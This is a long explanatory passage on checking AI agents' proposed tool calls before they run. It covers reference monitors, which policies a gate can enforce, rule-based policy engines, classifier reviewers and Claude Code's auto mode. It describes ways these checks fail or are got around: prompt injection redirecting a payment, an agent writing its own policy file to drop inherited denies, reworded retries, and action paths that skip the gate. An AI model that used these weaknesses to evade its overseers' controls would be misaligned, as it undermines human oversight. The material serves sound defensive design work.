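# Checking AI agents' proposed actions against security policy before they run: automatic vetoes, human reviewers and short review windows

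## What it means to veto a proposal before it runs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as running shell commands, sending email, editing files or moving money, and other software carries them out. Because picking an action and carrying it out are separate steps, a developer can put a check between them. The check may be code that evaluates written rules, a second AI model that judges the action, or a person who clicks allow or deny. It enforces a security policy, the set of rules that forbids some actions, permits others and requires approval for the rest. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory of such checks decades before language models could take actions, and most of it applies to AI agents.

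A proposal is an action the agent has put forward but that has not yet run. A gate is the point between proposal and execution where something can stop the action. A veto is a refusal that stops a proposal regardless of its other merits.

### From the model's output to an effect

Suppose a user tells an assistant that handles email and payments to pay a supplier's invoice. The model processes the invoice and outputs a tool call, a structured request that names an outside function and supplies its arguments. Here, the call names a transfer function and gives a recipient and an amount. No money has moved yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's application extracts the name and arguments, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then outputs another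 tool call or a final answer. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification of a common standard for connecting models to outside software, describes the same pattern, in which a client program sends a server the tool's name and arguments and the server sends back a result.

The obvious place for a gate is inside the application, after the tool call arrives and before the function runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends the call, works out what state the system would be in if the call ran, and tests that projected state against the policy. If the test fails, the monitor discards the projected state and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else. If the test passes, the tool runs and the projected state becomes the actual state. For the invoice, the state might be the total paid to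 the supplier today, and the test might compare the new total with a daily cap.

Some tools run before the application can veto them. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and these operations have usually finished by the time the application receives the response. The developer therefore has to decide in advance whether to enable these tools at all.

A gate can also check actions at a lower level than the tool call. A tool call to run a script looks like one proposal, but the script may open hundreds of files and network connections. *AgentBouncer* (2026) evaluates each system call before it executes. System calls are a running program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a process. Checking them individually blocks a malicious step in the script while letting the harmless steps run. A system call alone reveals little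 about its purpose, so when the preset profile does not settle whether to allow one, *AgentBouncer* passes the user's task and the original tool call to a language model that judges whether the access is necessary and safe.

*Kairos* (2026) also delays the decision. Its monitor sits where data enters and leaves the machine. It can hold an outgoing effect while the agent continues provisionally, then decide whether to allow it when it is due for release. This helps when the monitor still lacks information about where the data came from or what the user intended, but not when a request fetches a web page, because the agent needs the page to continue.

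The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show the user its inputs before the call runs. The specification uses "should" for both recommendations and "must" for requirements. It also leaves the interface to the developer, so each application's developer decides whether to let a person veto calls.

### Why a veto is different from a large penalty

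One example policy in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. Suppose an agent proposes to send a customer list to an unapproved outside auditor who needs it by five o'clock. (The case and its numbers are invented.) A scoring system that awards 9 points for usefulness, deducts 6 for the breach and runs any action with a total above zero would send the email, because the total is 3. A veto would block the email because it breaches the policy, however useful sending it would be.

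Raising the penalty to 20 would reverse this result, but a proposal with a usefulness of 25 would still get through. A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty. This matters more for agents than for most software because an attacker can inflate the apparent benefit through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads. A note in the auditor's email about a regulator's deadline might add ten points to the score, but it would not change a veto unless the rule itself contained an exception for deadlines.

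Applying a veto can still require judgement. Whether an email contains personal data depends on what the text means. A classifier would estimate how likely a violation is, regardless of how worthwhile the email would be, and compare that score with a threshold. A strict rule can therefore depend on an unreliable detector, whereas checking a daily payment cap requires only addition.

Vetoes are also simple to combine. If a policy consists of several rules, it rejects a run whenever any one of them rejects it, as Fred Schneider of Cornell University set out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Adding a rule can never allow something that an older rule stops, but it can easily stop something harmless. At the extreme, a gate that blocks everything satisfies every such rule but prevents the agent from doing any work.

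In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic argued that firm rules make a model's conduct more predictable, transparent and testable, but can produce bad results in situations nobody foresaw. The company therefore keeps "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours and relies on the model's judgement elsewhere. The constitution guides the model's own behaviour, whereas a gate checks proposed actions from outside the model, but people writing rules for a gate face the same trade-off.

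### Anderson's three conditions

A veto is worth only as much as the mechanism behind it. The standard test comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

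- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check can switch it off.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same conditions.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. A hardware check confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs called on the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the check did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

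*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that a rule written into an agent's prompt cannot work as a security mechanism, because the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, and that text can override it. The check has to be outside the model, and every path the agent can use to act has to pass through it. *Governed MCP* (2026) shows how hard this is to get right. Its author had claimed that the system checked all 123 paths from agent to operating system, but withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 paths, 43 of them checked.

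*Agenra* (2026) comes closest to meeting the third condition, with a small core written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove theorems about their code. A language model used as a reviewer is the furthest from meeting it, because nobody can test a large neural network exhaustively. Human reviewers don't meet it either. Designers use both anyway because some rules require judgement that no small program has. *Agenra*'s proofs cover only the written policy, and the monitor cannot enforce a rule that somebody forgot to write. If an attacker corrupts the address book, the monitor will approve a message to the wrong address.

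### What a gate can enforce by watching one run

Even a gate that fully meets Anderson's standard cannot enforce some policies. Schneider considered every mechanism that observes the steps of a running system and halts it when the next step would violate the policy. Such a mechanism can use only the steps so far, not future steps or other runs that might have happened. Any policy it can enforce must therefore meet three requirements.

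First, the policy must apply to each run separately. If P is the policy and S is the set of runs a system can produce, there must be some test p on single runs such that P(S) is true exactly when p(s) is true for every run s in S. Second, once a partial run is unacceptable, no continuation may make it acceptable, because the run might end there. Third, every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which in effect require that some bad thing never happens.

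Schneider's example is a rule that bars sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In the first, the program may do anything. Reading a file moves the monitor to the second, where any attempt to send a message halts the program. A monitor that watches only one run can therefore still take earlier actions into account. A gate needs a record of earlier steps to catch a cumulative violation, which is a breach visible only when a proposal is read together with those steps.

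A gate that can only allow or block actions cannot enforce a requirement that something must eventually happen. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have complied. A mechanism that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives enforces the rule, which is why designs like *Kairos* are attractive.

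Although every policy a monitor can enforce is a safety property, a monitor cannot enforce all safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that no user may be locked out for more than a set number of seconds, because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later rebuilt the theory around the difference between actions a monitor can prevent and actions it can only observe. A developer's application, for instance, can usually observe but not prevent a web search that runs on Anthropic's servers.

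Information flow fails the first requirement because whether a secret influenced an output depends on what the output would have been had the secret been different, which a single run doesn't show. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Two weeks might have identical free slots. In one, the Monday block is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers Tuesday. In the other, it is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers Thursday. Both offers are truthful and permitted, but the difference between them leaks information about why the user is busy. A gate that checks one week at a time can't compare the two offers, so it can't detect the leak.

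Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm catches none of these leaks. Each run complies with the rule when judged alone, so a monitor that allows every compliant run must allow them all. The monitor could enforce a stricter rule instead, such as blocking every message once the assistant has read the calendar, but then the assistant could not schedule anything.

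They also showed nine language models an artificially constructed pair of runs. The models approved nearly everything when they reviewed one action at a time, but flagged the leak when they saw both runs together. This result supports the theorem but doesn't show how often such leaks occur in real use. In an audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every class of failure tested.

### Whether silence means no or yes

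A check that involves a human reviewer needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. Under prior approval, a proposal runs only if the reviewer approves it, so an inattentive reviewer causes delays. Under an objection window, a proposal runs unless someone objects within a set time, so an inattentive reviewer lets actions run unreviewed.

The UK Parliament uses both approval and veto for statutory instruments, the detailed laws that ministers write under powers from an Act. Under the affirmative procedure, an instrument normally needs a vote of approval before it becomes law. Under the negative procedure, it becomes law without a vote of approval unless either House annuls it within a set period, usually 40 days, according to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, says around 75% of instruments take the negative route.

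MPs have rejected only six instruments of the main negative type since the governing Act of 1946, most recently in 1979, according to the Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament. Refusals are just as rare for affirmative instruments, which require approval. The last one to fail in the Commons did so in July 1978, according to UK Parliament. Government majorities therefore probably explain the rarity of refusals more than the objection window or other procedure does.

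The difference affects who has to act. An MP who objects must table a motion and secure time to debate it, which a backbencher is unlikely to get. The Hansard Society describes three debates that took place after the 40 days for objecting had run out. By convention, an instrument waits at least 21 days before taking effect, so it can be in force before the 40 days are over. Parliament can still annul it then, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. An objection window can prevent an irreversible action only if the action waits until the window has closed.

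### Missed violations and false stops

A gate's false negative rate is the share of violating proposals it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless proposals it stops. If the gate relies on a score, moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. Ray shows that the best achievable trade-off depends on the information available, and that no combination of judges using the same information can beat it. Better information can improve the trade-off.

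Because violations are usually rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most vetoes are wrong. In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which violate the policy. The gate misses 10% of violations and wrongly stops 1% of the other actions. It therefore stops 9 violations and about 100 harmless actions, so only about 1 in 12 stops is correct. A person who spends 30 seconds reviewing each stop needs about 55 minutes, most of it for actions that should have gone ahead. Any violation the reviewer approves by mistake adds to the one the gate missed.

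Even if the gate caught all 10 violations, those figures would barely change, and 1 stop in 11 would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 19 stops, nearly half of them correct, and the reviewer could check them all in under ten minutes. Without the gate, reviewing all 10,000 proposals at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours.

The arithmetic treats the proposals as fixed, and Ray warns that error rates measured that way may not hold once blocking changes what the agent proposes next. Agents do retry after being blocked, and if each reworded attempt at a forbidden action had an independent 10% chance of getting past the check, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower, but it usually won't be the 10% measured by testing single proposals.

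## Policy engines that check each tool call against written rules

A policy engine is software that compares a proposed tool call with written rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" sends the call to a person. The same facts and rules always produce the same verdict, and anyone who doubts a verdict can look up the rule behind it. This makes a policy engine the easiest kind of gate to test. How well it protects a system depends on the facts it receives, which cases the rule writers anticipated, and whether the agent's actions pass through it.

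### From a tool call to a verdict

The engine intercepts each call before the tool runs, collects facts about the call, checks them against the rules and returns a verdict. In Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for software that controls agents, every intercepted call carries the tool's name and arguments and may carry identifiers for the call and the agent. The application that runs the agent supplies other facts, such as how many calls the agent has already made. A rule pairs a condition on one of these facts with an action. One example rule in the specification denies any call to a tool named "execute_code".

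Suppose an invented company lets an agent issue refunds and send email for its staff, and writes two rules:

1. Deny a refund above $500 unless the employee using the agent is a manager.
2. Deny an email that carries a confidential attachment to a recipient outside the company.

The company permits other refunds and emails, and denies every other tool. Three proposals arrive.

| Proposal | Facts that matter | Verdict |
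|---|---|---|
| A clerk's agent proposes an $800 refund | Amount above $500; role is clerk | Deny, under rule 1 |
| A manager's agent proposes to email a confidential price list to a supplier | Label is confidential; recipient is outside | Deny, under rule 2 |
| A clerk's agent proposes a $300 refund | Amount below $500 | Allow |

The manager's role doesn't affect the second proposal, because only rule 1 has an exception for managers. If the company would rather have a manager decide on large refunds case by case, it can have rule 1 return "ask", and the $800 refund will wait for approval.

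The engine should get each fact from a source the agent cannot influence. The employee's role should come from the login system and the attachment's label from the document store. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents under rules set by the surrounding application, and one of its example rules relies on a value the model supplies. The rule lets a customer-support agent send a drafted reply when a "confidence" value is at least 0.9, but the model provides that value as an argument in the call being checked. An attacker who can get the model to send a bad reply can probably also get it to report a confidence of 0.95.

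### Defaults, precedence and broken calls

The $300 refund breaks neither rule, but whether it may run depends on what the engine does when no rule forbids a call. Under default deny, the engine refuses any call that no rule permits, so the company needs a rule that permits refunds. Under default allow, the engine runs any call that no rule forbids. If a developer later adds a tool for issuing gift vouchers, default deny blocks it until somebody writes a rule permitting it, while default allow lets the clerk's agent issue an $800 voucher instead of the refund.

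Several of these engines allow tool calls by default, although denying them by default is safer. In Microsoft's specification, the default action is allow, and an empty list of allowed tools permits every tool. In *Agentao*, a call that matches no rule runs unless its tool's description requires confirmation. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a beta feature of its software-development platform, describes three settings for each tool: Always Allow, Always Ask and Always Deny. Read-only tools run without a prompt, and tools that write or delete require the user's approval, but a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. These defaults are probably for convenience, since an engine that blocks everything on its first day is hard to adopt.

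Two rules can also match the same call and conflict. If deny takes precedence over allow, any matching deny rule blocks the call. Microsoft requires implementations to offer this option, but by default the engine tries rules in order of priority and applies the first match.

Microsoft's format permits only one condition per rule, but the refund rule has two, the amount and the role. A developer might split it into a high-priority rule that allows calls from managers and a lower-priority rule that denies refunds above $500. With first-match evaluation, refunds work as intended, but if the attachment rule also has a lower priority than the manager rule, the manager's confidential email goes out because the engine stops at the manager rule. If deny rules take precedence, the email stays blocked, but so does a manager's legitimate $800 refund. Moving the attachment rule to the top fixes the first-match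 version, but any deny rule later added below the manager rule still won't apply to managers. A more robust fix is to have the application compute "refund above the limit and no manager" as a single fact and pass that to the engine.

Large organisations have a further problem, because a central security team and a local team may both write rules. In Microsoft's draft design, policy files sit in folders, and a file in a subfolder cannot replace a parent folder's deny rule with an allow rule of the same name, even one with a higher priority. The subfolder's file can, however, switch off inheritance, which drops all the parent policies, including denies. It can also add a higher-priority allow rule under a new name. The engine would try that rule first, although under another passage of the draft a deny from any source blocks the action. An agent that can write to the subfolder might create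 such a file itself, which would breach Anderson's condition that the mechanism be tamper-proof. GitLab has a simpler approach, in which a project's rule must be at least as strict as the wider group's.

A gate fails closed if it blocks whatever it cannot evaluate. *Agentao* does not run a call that is malformed or names an unknown tool, and returns an error to the model. Microsoft's specification requires a denial whenever evaluation ends in an unhandled error. Many malformed calls cause no error, though. The specification treats any condition on a missing fact as false, and a deny rule whose condition is false does nothing. A rule that denies outside attachments when "label equals confidential" therefore misses a price list that nobody has labelled, and under default allow the supplier receives the file. Default deny, combined with a rule that allows outside attachments only when their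 label is "public", would stop it. The specification also lets each implementation decide the result of comparing a refund amount sent as the text "800" with the number 500, provided the engine does not crash.

Microsoft's draft also contradicts itself about what happens when an outside policy engine fails. Its own engine can consult outside engines when none of its rules match. Under one section, it skips a failed outside engine and applies the default action, which is to allow the call unless someone has changed that setting. Another section requires a denial when communication with an outside engine fails. GitLab's documentation is clearer on this point. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

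### ActGov: rules over facts that a model extracts

The invented company's facts were easy to obtain. A rule against prompt injection needs harder ones, such as whether a bank account number came from the user or from an attacker's email. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, built a policy engine for this problem. Its rules fall into three classes:

- **Task permissions** give the agent the minimum tools and resources that the user's original request calls for. The engine blocks anything outside them, which amounts to default deny.
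- **Hard invariants** apply to every task. One denies sending login credentials to an untrusted web address.
- **Procedural obligations** cover uncertain cases, such as an argument the model made up itself, and require approval or another step first.

The published policies contain 19 rules: one task permission, 15 hard invariants and three procedural obligations. Zhang and colleagues had a language model draft and refine them. They instructed the model, when refining the rules, to give deny and approval rules priority over allow rules and to use evidence from attacks only to tighten permissions.

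While the agent is working, a language model extracts some of the facts, but ordinary code decides whether the action may run. The code computes every fact it can, such as whether a tool sends data out or whether the task permits deletion. For facts that require reading, the model chooses from fixed lists. For example, it assigns the source of an argument to one of six categories, including "explicit user target", "trusted task artifact" and "untrusted injected content". The code then combines the facts and evaluates the rules.

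In the previous section's invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and an attacker has planted an instruction in another email to send the money to a different account. The agent proposes a transfer to the attacker's account. Code establishes that the task permits outgoing payments, so the task permission does not stop the call. The model then labels the account number "untrusted injected content", and a hard invariant denies the transfer. The right account number also comes from a document rather than from the user, so the verdict depends on whether the model can tell the supplier's invoice from the planted instruction.

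Zhang and colleagues say that their engine does not rely on the agent's own model to recognise malicious instructions. That is true of the final decision, but the extracting model can choose the label "injected" and is also asked whether a calendar entry looks like an injection. The design replaces one open-ended judgement with several narrow ones, which are easier to test and harder for an attacker to manipulate. If one of them is wrong, the engine applies its rules to a false fact.

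Before deployment, a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, tests the drafted rules. For each safety requirement A, it looks for facts r and a verdict v that are possible under the policy P but violate the requirement:

there exist r, v such that P(r, v) and not A(r, v)

If the solver finds such a case, the rules have a gap or a conflict and the developers revise them. If it proves that no such case exists, the policy meets that requirement for every combination of facts in the model. Like *Agenra*'s proofs, this proof covers only what somebody wrote down. It also assumes the extracted facts are correct.

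Zhang and colleagues tested the engine on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two collections of tasks that test agents against prompt injection. In AgentDyn, the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties, which makes malicious ones harder to identify. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them, first without and then with ActGov.

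| Agent's model | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 6.9% → 0% | 85.7% → 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% | 3.1% → 0% | 85.7% → 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% | 3.6% → 0% | 65.3% → 61.2% |

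On AgentDyn, one or two of about 280 attacks still succeeded with each model. The drop in completed tasks ranged from nothing to almost 17 percentage points. DeepSeek-v4-pro had the largest drop. With that model on AgentDyn, the engine prevented about 8 successful attacks in every 100 attacked runs and lost about 17 completed tasks in every 100 ordinary ones. Ordinary runs far outnumber attacked ones in most workplaces, so whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage a successful attack would do. It might well be worthwhile for an agent that can empty a bank account.

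Other defences did worse than ActGov on AgentDyn. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, Progent, an earlier system of rules on tools and arguments, completed 21.7% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL, which separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, completed none with any of the four models. On AgentDojo, however, Progent with DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 81.6% of ordinary tasks, more than ActGov, and let 0.8% of attacks through.

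Agents completed far fewer tasks under a policy written for a different benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo policy to AgentDyn tasks, no attack succeeded, but task completion was 10%, compared with 60% under AgentDyn's own policy. When they applied the AgentDyn policy to AgentDojo tasks, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. They describe this as consistent with a design that puts security first. The results in the table therefore required a policy fitted to each benchmark, with GPT-5.5 drafting rules over ten rounds and people reviewing them. When the researchers removed human review, halved the training material and ran five rounds, completion on AgentDyn ranged from 28% to 53%, depending on which model drafted the rules, and attack success stayed at or below 0.7%.

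The test probably overstates how well the engine works, for two reasons. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attack, and the researchers split the pairs between training and testing, so the same attack could appear in both sets with different tasks. Both benchmarks also predate ActGov, so nobody wrote their attacks to fool its fact extractor. An attacker who knew the categories would try to make the planted account number look like a trusted part of the task.

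### Does it matter how the rules are written?

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three versions of the same policy, written as logic rules, as hand-written Python code, and as instructions to a language model, gpt-oss-120b. All three received the same structured facts about the tools and the task, then checked 20 scenarios. The agent made a single call in 12 scenarios and took several steps in the other eight, such as reading sensitive data and then opening a network connection.

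Each version got all 20 right. Ravindran and Deochake warn that the set is small and that they designed the scenarios together with the rules. The result therefore shows that the three versions carry out the policy as intended, but not how they would handle cases the authors hadn't considered. Even if the 20 cases had been independent and drawn at random, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

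The tie still suggests that the notation matters less than one might expect once the facts are right and the policy is complete. The logic rules have practical advantages, since they give the same answer each time and show which conditions led to it. The language model needed about 2,700 tokens of input, roughly 2,000 words, for each decision.

Better facts did not always lead to better decisions. Ravindran and Deochake also used the three versions to decide whether to admit tools at all, with eight harmless tools and eight malicious copies. Using each tool's description, system calls and observed effects, the logic rules rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. When the researchers added source code analysis, the rules caught a seventh malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones. One was an administration tool that could run code and capture the screen, as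 many administration tools legitimately can. The rules could not determine from these abilities what the tool's makers intended it for.

### Turning a policy document into checks

Most companies already have written policies, but they wrote them for employees. ToolGuard, a 2025 design by Zwerdling and colleagues, compiles such documents into executable checks that run before an agent's tool calls. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes another such compiler in detail. Its system, JevAct, checks an agent's "write" calls, which change something in the outside world, such as a booking.

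The compiler is a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which does its work before the agent starts. It reads the policy and the descriptions of the tools, then produces three things for each write tool:

- a list of yes-or-no questions, each about one fact;
- a logical rule that combines the answers;
- a Python function that works out dates, amounts and counts from the tool records.

For an airline's cancellation tool, the questions include whether any flight in the booking has already departed, whether the customer asked to cancel, and whether the customer confirmed the details. When the agent proposes a cancellation, the Python function computes the answers it can from the records. A small second model answers the questions that require reading the conversation, and the rule turns the answers into a verdict.

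Translation errors can enter at each stage. The airline permits a cancellation if any one of four conditions is met: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is for business class, or insurance covers the reason. A compiler that required all four would refuse almost every valid cancellation, so JevAct has a separate step for writing the rule that combines them.

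A subtler error occurs when nobody has mentioned a rule's condition. A telephone company's troubleshooting policy, for example, says to enable roaming for customers who are travelling. An early translation counted that step as settled if the customer was not travelling, which wrongly included cases where nobody had asked. The developers had to instruct the compiler to treat undiscussed conditions as open and have the agent ask about them.

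The compiler's quality filter might also delete valid rules. It discards any question on which the second model confidently reports a violation in more than 10% of trial calls, because such a question is assumed to be hard to answer from the available evidence. The filter has no record of which trial calls were actually wrong, so it cannot distinguish a badly worded question from a sound rule that the agent often breaks. It removed 17 of the airline's 86 questions.

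The largest gap was in what the policy covered. The developers labelled 260 trial calls and found 101 incorrect ones. Of these, 42 broke none of the rules in the compiled questions, because the questions encode the company's policy and these errors concerned what the customer had asked for. Perfect answers to every question would therefore have caught at most 59 of the 101.

JevAct also falls short of a veto. It counts an answer as "no" only if the second model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so uncertain answers favour the agent. After JevAct has sent a write call back twice, it lets the agent's next proposal run unchecked. The designers chose this limit so that JevAct could not block the agent indefinitely. That is reasonable for keeping a booking service running but unsuitable for preventing an action that must never happen.

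In a single trial on 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, success rose from 50% without the gate to 72% with it. The Python checks alone reached 68%, and the model's questions alone reached 57%. Sending every write call back once without checking it gave no improvement, so the checks themselves seem to have helped this agent. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, rechecking every call worked as well as the full gate. These rates measure successful customer service and include many errors unrelated to security, but they support dividing the work so that code handles whatever the records can establish.

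### Actions the engine never sees

Everything so far assumes that the proposed action reaches the engine. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that no action can have an outside effect without first passing ActGov's check. *Governed MCP* had to withdraw a claim of complete coverage after a recount, which suggests that such assumptions often fail. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) sets out to measure coverage across different designs.

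They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. Some are tool calls over a network or through a local connection. In less visible paths, a tool writes a file directly, a background process continues after its call has ended, or the agent schedules a job for another program to run later. They then worked out which paths a control would check from each of eight positions, one of which was no control at all. The "agent program" in the table is the software around the model that sends its tool calls to the tools.

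| Position of the control | What it can inspect | Paths it always checks |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 of 15 |
| Gateway in front of networked tools | Full tool request | 1 |
| Same gateway, with direct network access blocked | Full tool request | 1 |
| Gateway that carries all tool servers' traffic, with direct network access blocked | Full tool request | 3 |
| Permission settings in the agent program | Tool name, arguments, session | 5 |
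| Permission settings plus a gateway | Both of the above | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the agent program | Argument values | 5 |
| Operating-system kernel | System calls | 13 |

The table leaves out paths whose coverage depends on how a developer connects the parts. Most of the research systems in this section would sit inside the agent program, as does AgentSpec, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to test and an action to enforce. Adding a gateway to the agent program's own permissions gives the rules more information but covers no further paths. Five of the 15 paths, including direct file operations, background processes and scheduled jobs, avoid every control outside the kernel.

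The kernel is the core of the operating system, and nearly every action passes through it. A control there covers the most activity, but system calls contain little information about an action's purpose or about which tool call or user it came from. The invented company's refund rule would not work at that level, because "refund", "$800" and "manager" do not appear in a system call.

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions under each design and compared each control's log with a separate record from the kernel. Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials. Permission settings and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect with no policy check. ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions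 and stopped one of them. It missed the eighth, a network message sent by a method it did not monitor, and all seven tool calls.

Each arrangement checked seven of the 15 actions, and the two together would have checked 14. ActPlane's result is far below the 13 of 15 paths that a control in the kernel could cover in principle, because a real control monitors only the events its developers chose.

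The test's 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table rests on analysis rather than measurement. The researchers replayed the actions from a script, without a language model. An action counted as "checked" if it passed through a control, even if a badly written rule then allowed it.

### What the rules leave out

The best argument for written rules is that mistakes can be traced and corrected. Microsoft's specification requires a log entry for every decision with the rule that matched, the verdict, the time and the facts as they stood. If the invented company finds that a confidential file went to a supplier, it can look up the missing label, correct the rule and rerun the same call to confirm that the engine now denies it. It can also rerun last month's calls to see what the new rule would have blocked by mistake. The company would have no such assurance with a model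 reviewer, because changing the reviewer's instructions may alter its judgement in unrelated cases. The advantage shrinks when a model extracts the facts, as in ActGov, because the same rules give a different verdict if the model labels the same account number differently on another day.

However, a rule can stop only what its author described. The clerk's agent can get around the $500 limit by issuing two $400 refunds, unless another rule limits the running total. It can also refund order 1014 when the clerk asked for order 1041, which breaks no company rule. The 42 incorrect calls that passed all of JevAct's questions suggest that such errors are common.

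Default deny is the usual answer to unwritten rules. It handles the new voucher tool well, but it can't stop a harmful use of a tool that the rules permit. It can also block much of an agent's legitimate work when that work changes, as the fall to 10% of tasks completed shows. A company whose agent fails at nine tasks in ten will probably loosen the rules or switch the engine off.

To account for intent, designers try to turn the user's request into facts the engine can use. ActGov's task permissions do this for tools and resources, so an agent summarising a document cannot send money. JevAct's compiler generates questions about whether the user asked for the action. Both help with actions that are very different from the request, but they help less with the wrong order number, where the tool, the amount and the kind of action all match what the user wanted. An engine could compare the number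 with the user's message, but someone would have to anticipate the need for that check in each kind of task.

Jin and colleagues make a more limited claim for *Agentao*, which they call a practical layer of control, not a formally verified one. They report no measurements of how well it works, and they advise combining it with checks on where tools come from and with sandboxes, which restrict the files and networks an agent can reach. Toyoda and colleagues also recommend pairing a control in the agent program with monitoring in the kernel. A second layer addresses actions that bypass the engine, but it is no better than the engine at detecting a wrong order number.

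The remaining calls go to a person through the ask verdict. In GitLab's system, the agent pauses and the user sees a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and Approve and Reject buttons. The user, who may know which order the customer meant, then decides. But by default the system shows a card for every write and every deletion, even when nothing looks wrong, so an agent that updates forty records one at a time produces forty cards.

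## Claude Code: human approval and an automated classifier compared

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's computer. At the start of 2026, a person had to approve most of these actions one at a time. In March, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks them instead, and by November auto mode was the default on every plan. Anthropic also tested both human reviewers and the second model on the same dangerous commands.

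### From approval prompts to auto mode

Claude Code's old default was to ask for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A developer who started a large task and went to lunch could return to find the agent waiting at its first prompt. Some developers therefore turned the prompts off, and Anthropic offered auto mode as a compromise.

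Auto mode began as an optional preview for customers on the Team plan. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and those using the models through a cloud provider still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched.

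*Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026), a developer's blog post of 23 November, described auto mode as the default on every Claude Code plan. According to Anthropic's more specific documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, on all plans and cloud providers. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and users who had already chosen another default keep that choice. Organisations that use the configuration for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

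The other modes remain available, and they differ mainly in who decides about a risky action.

| Mode | What runs without a decision | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | The user, one prompt at a time |
| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands inside the project | The user |
| Plan | Research only, with no edits until the user approves a plan | The user for the plan; usually the classifier for commands during planning |
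| Auto | Reading files, most edits inside the project | The classifier |
| Don't ask | What Manual permits, plus actions approved in advance | Nobody: Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Nobody, apart from a few exceptions such as deleting the home directory |

### Which actions reach the classifier

Auto mode first checks each proposed action against the written rules of the user and the organisation, as a policy engine would. A deny rule blocks a matching call in every mode. An allow rule normally lets the call run, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Many developers wrote such rules to save themselves clicks, but the rules would keep the commands that can do the most damage from ever reaching the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, stay in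 force.

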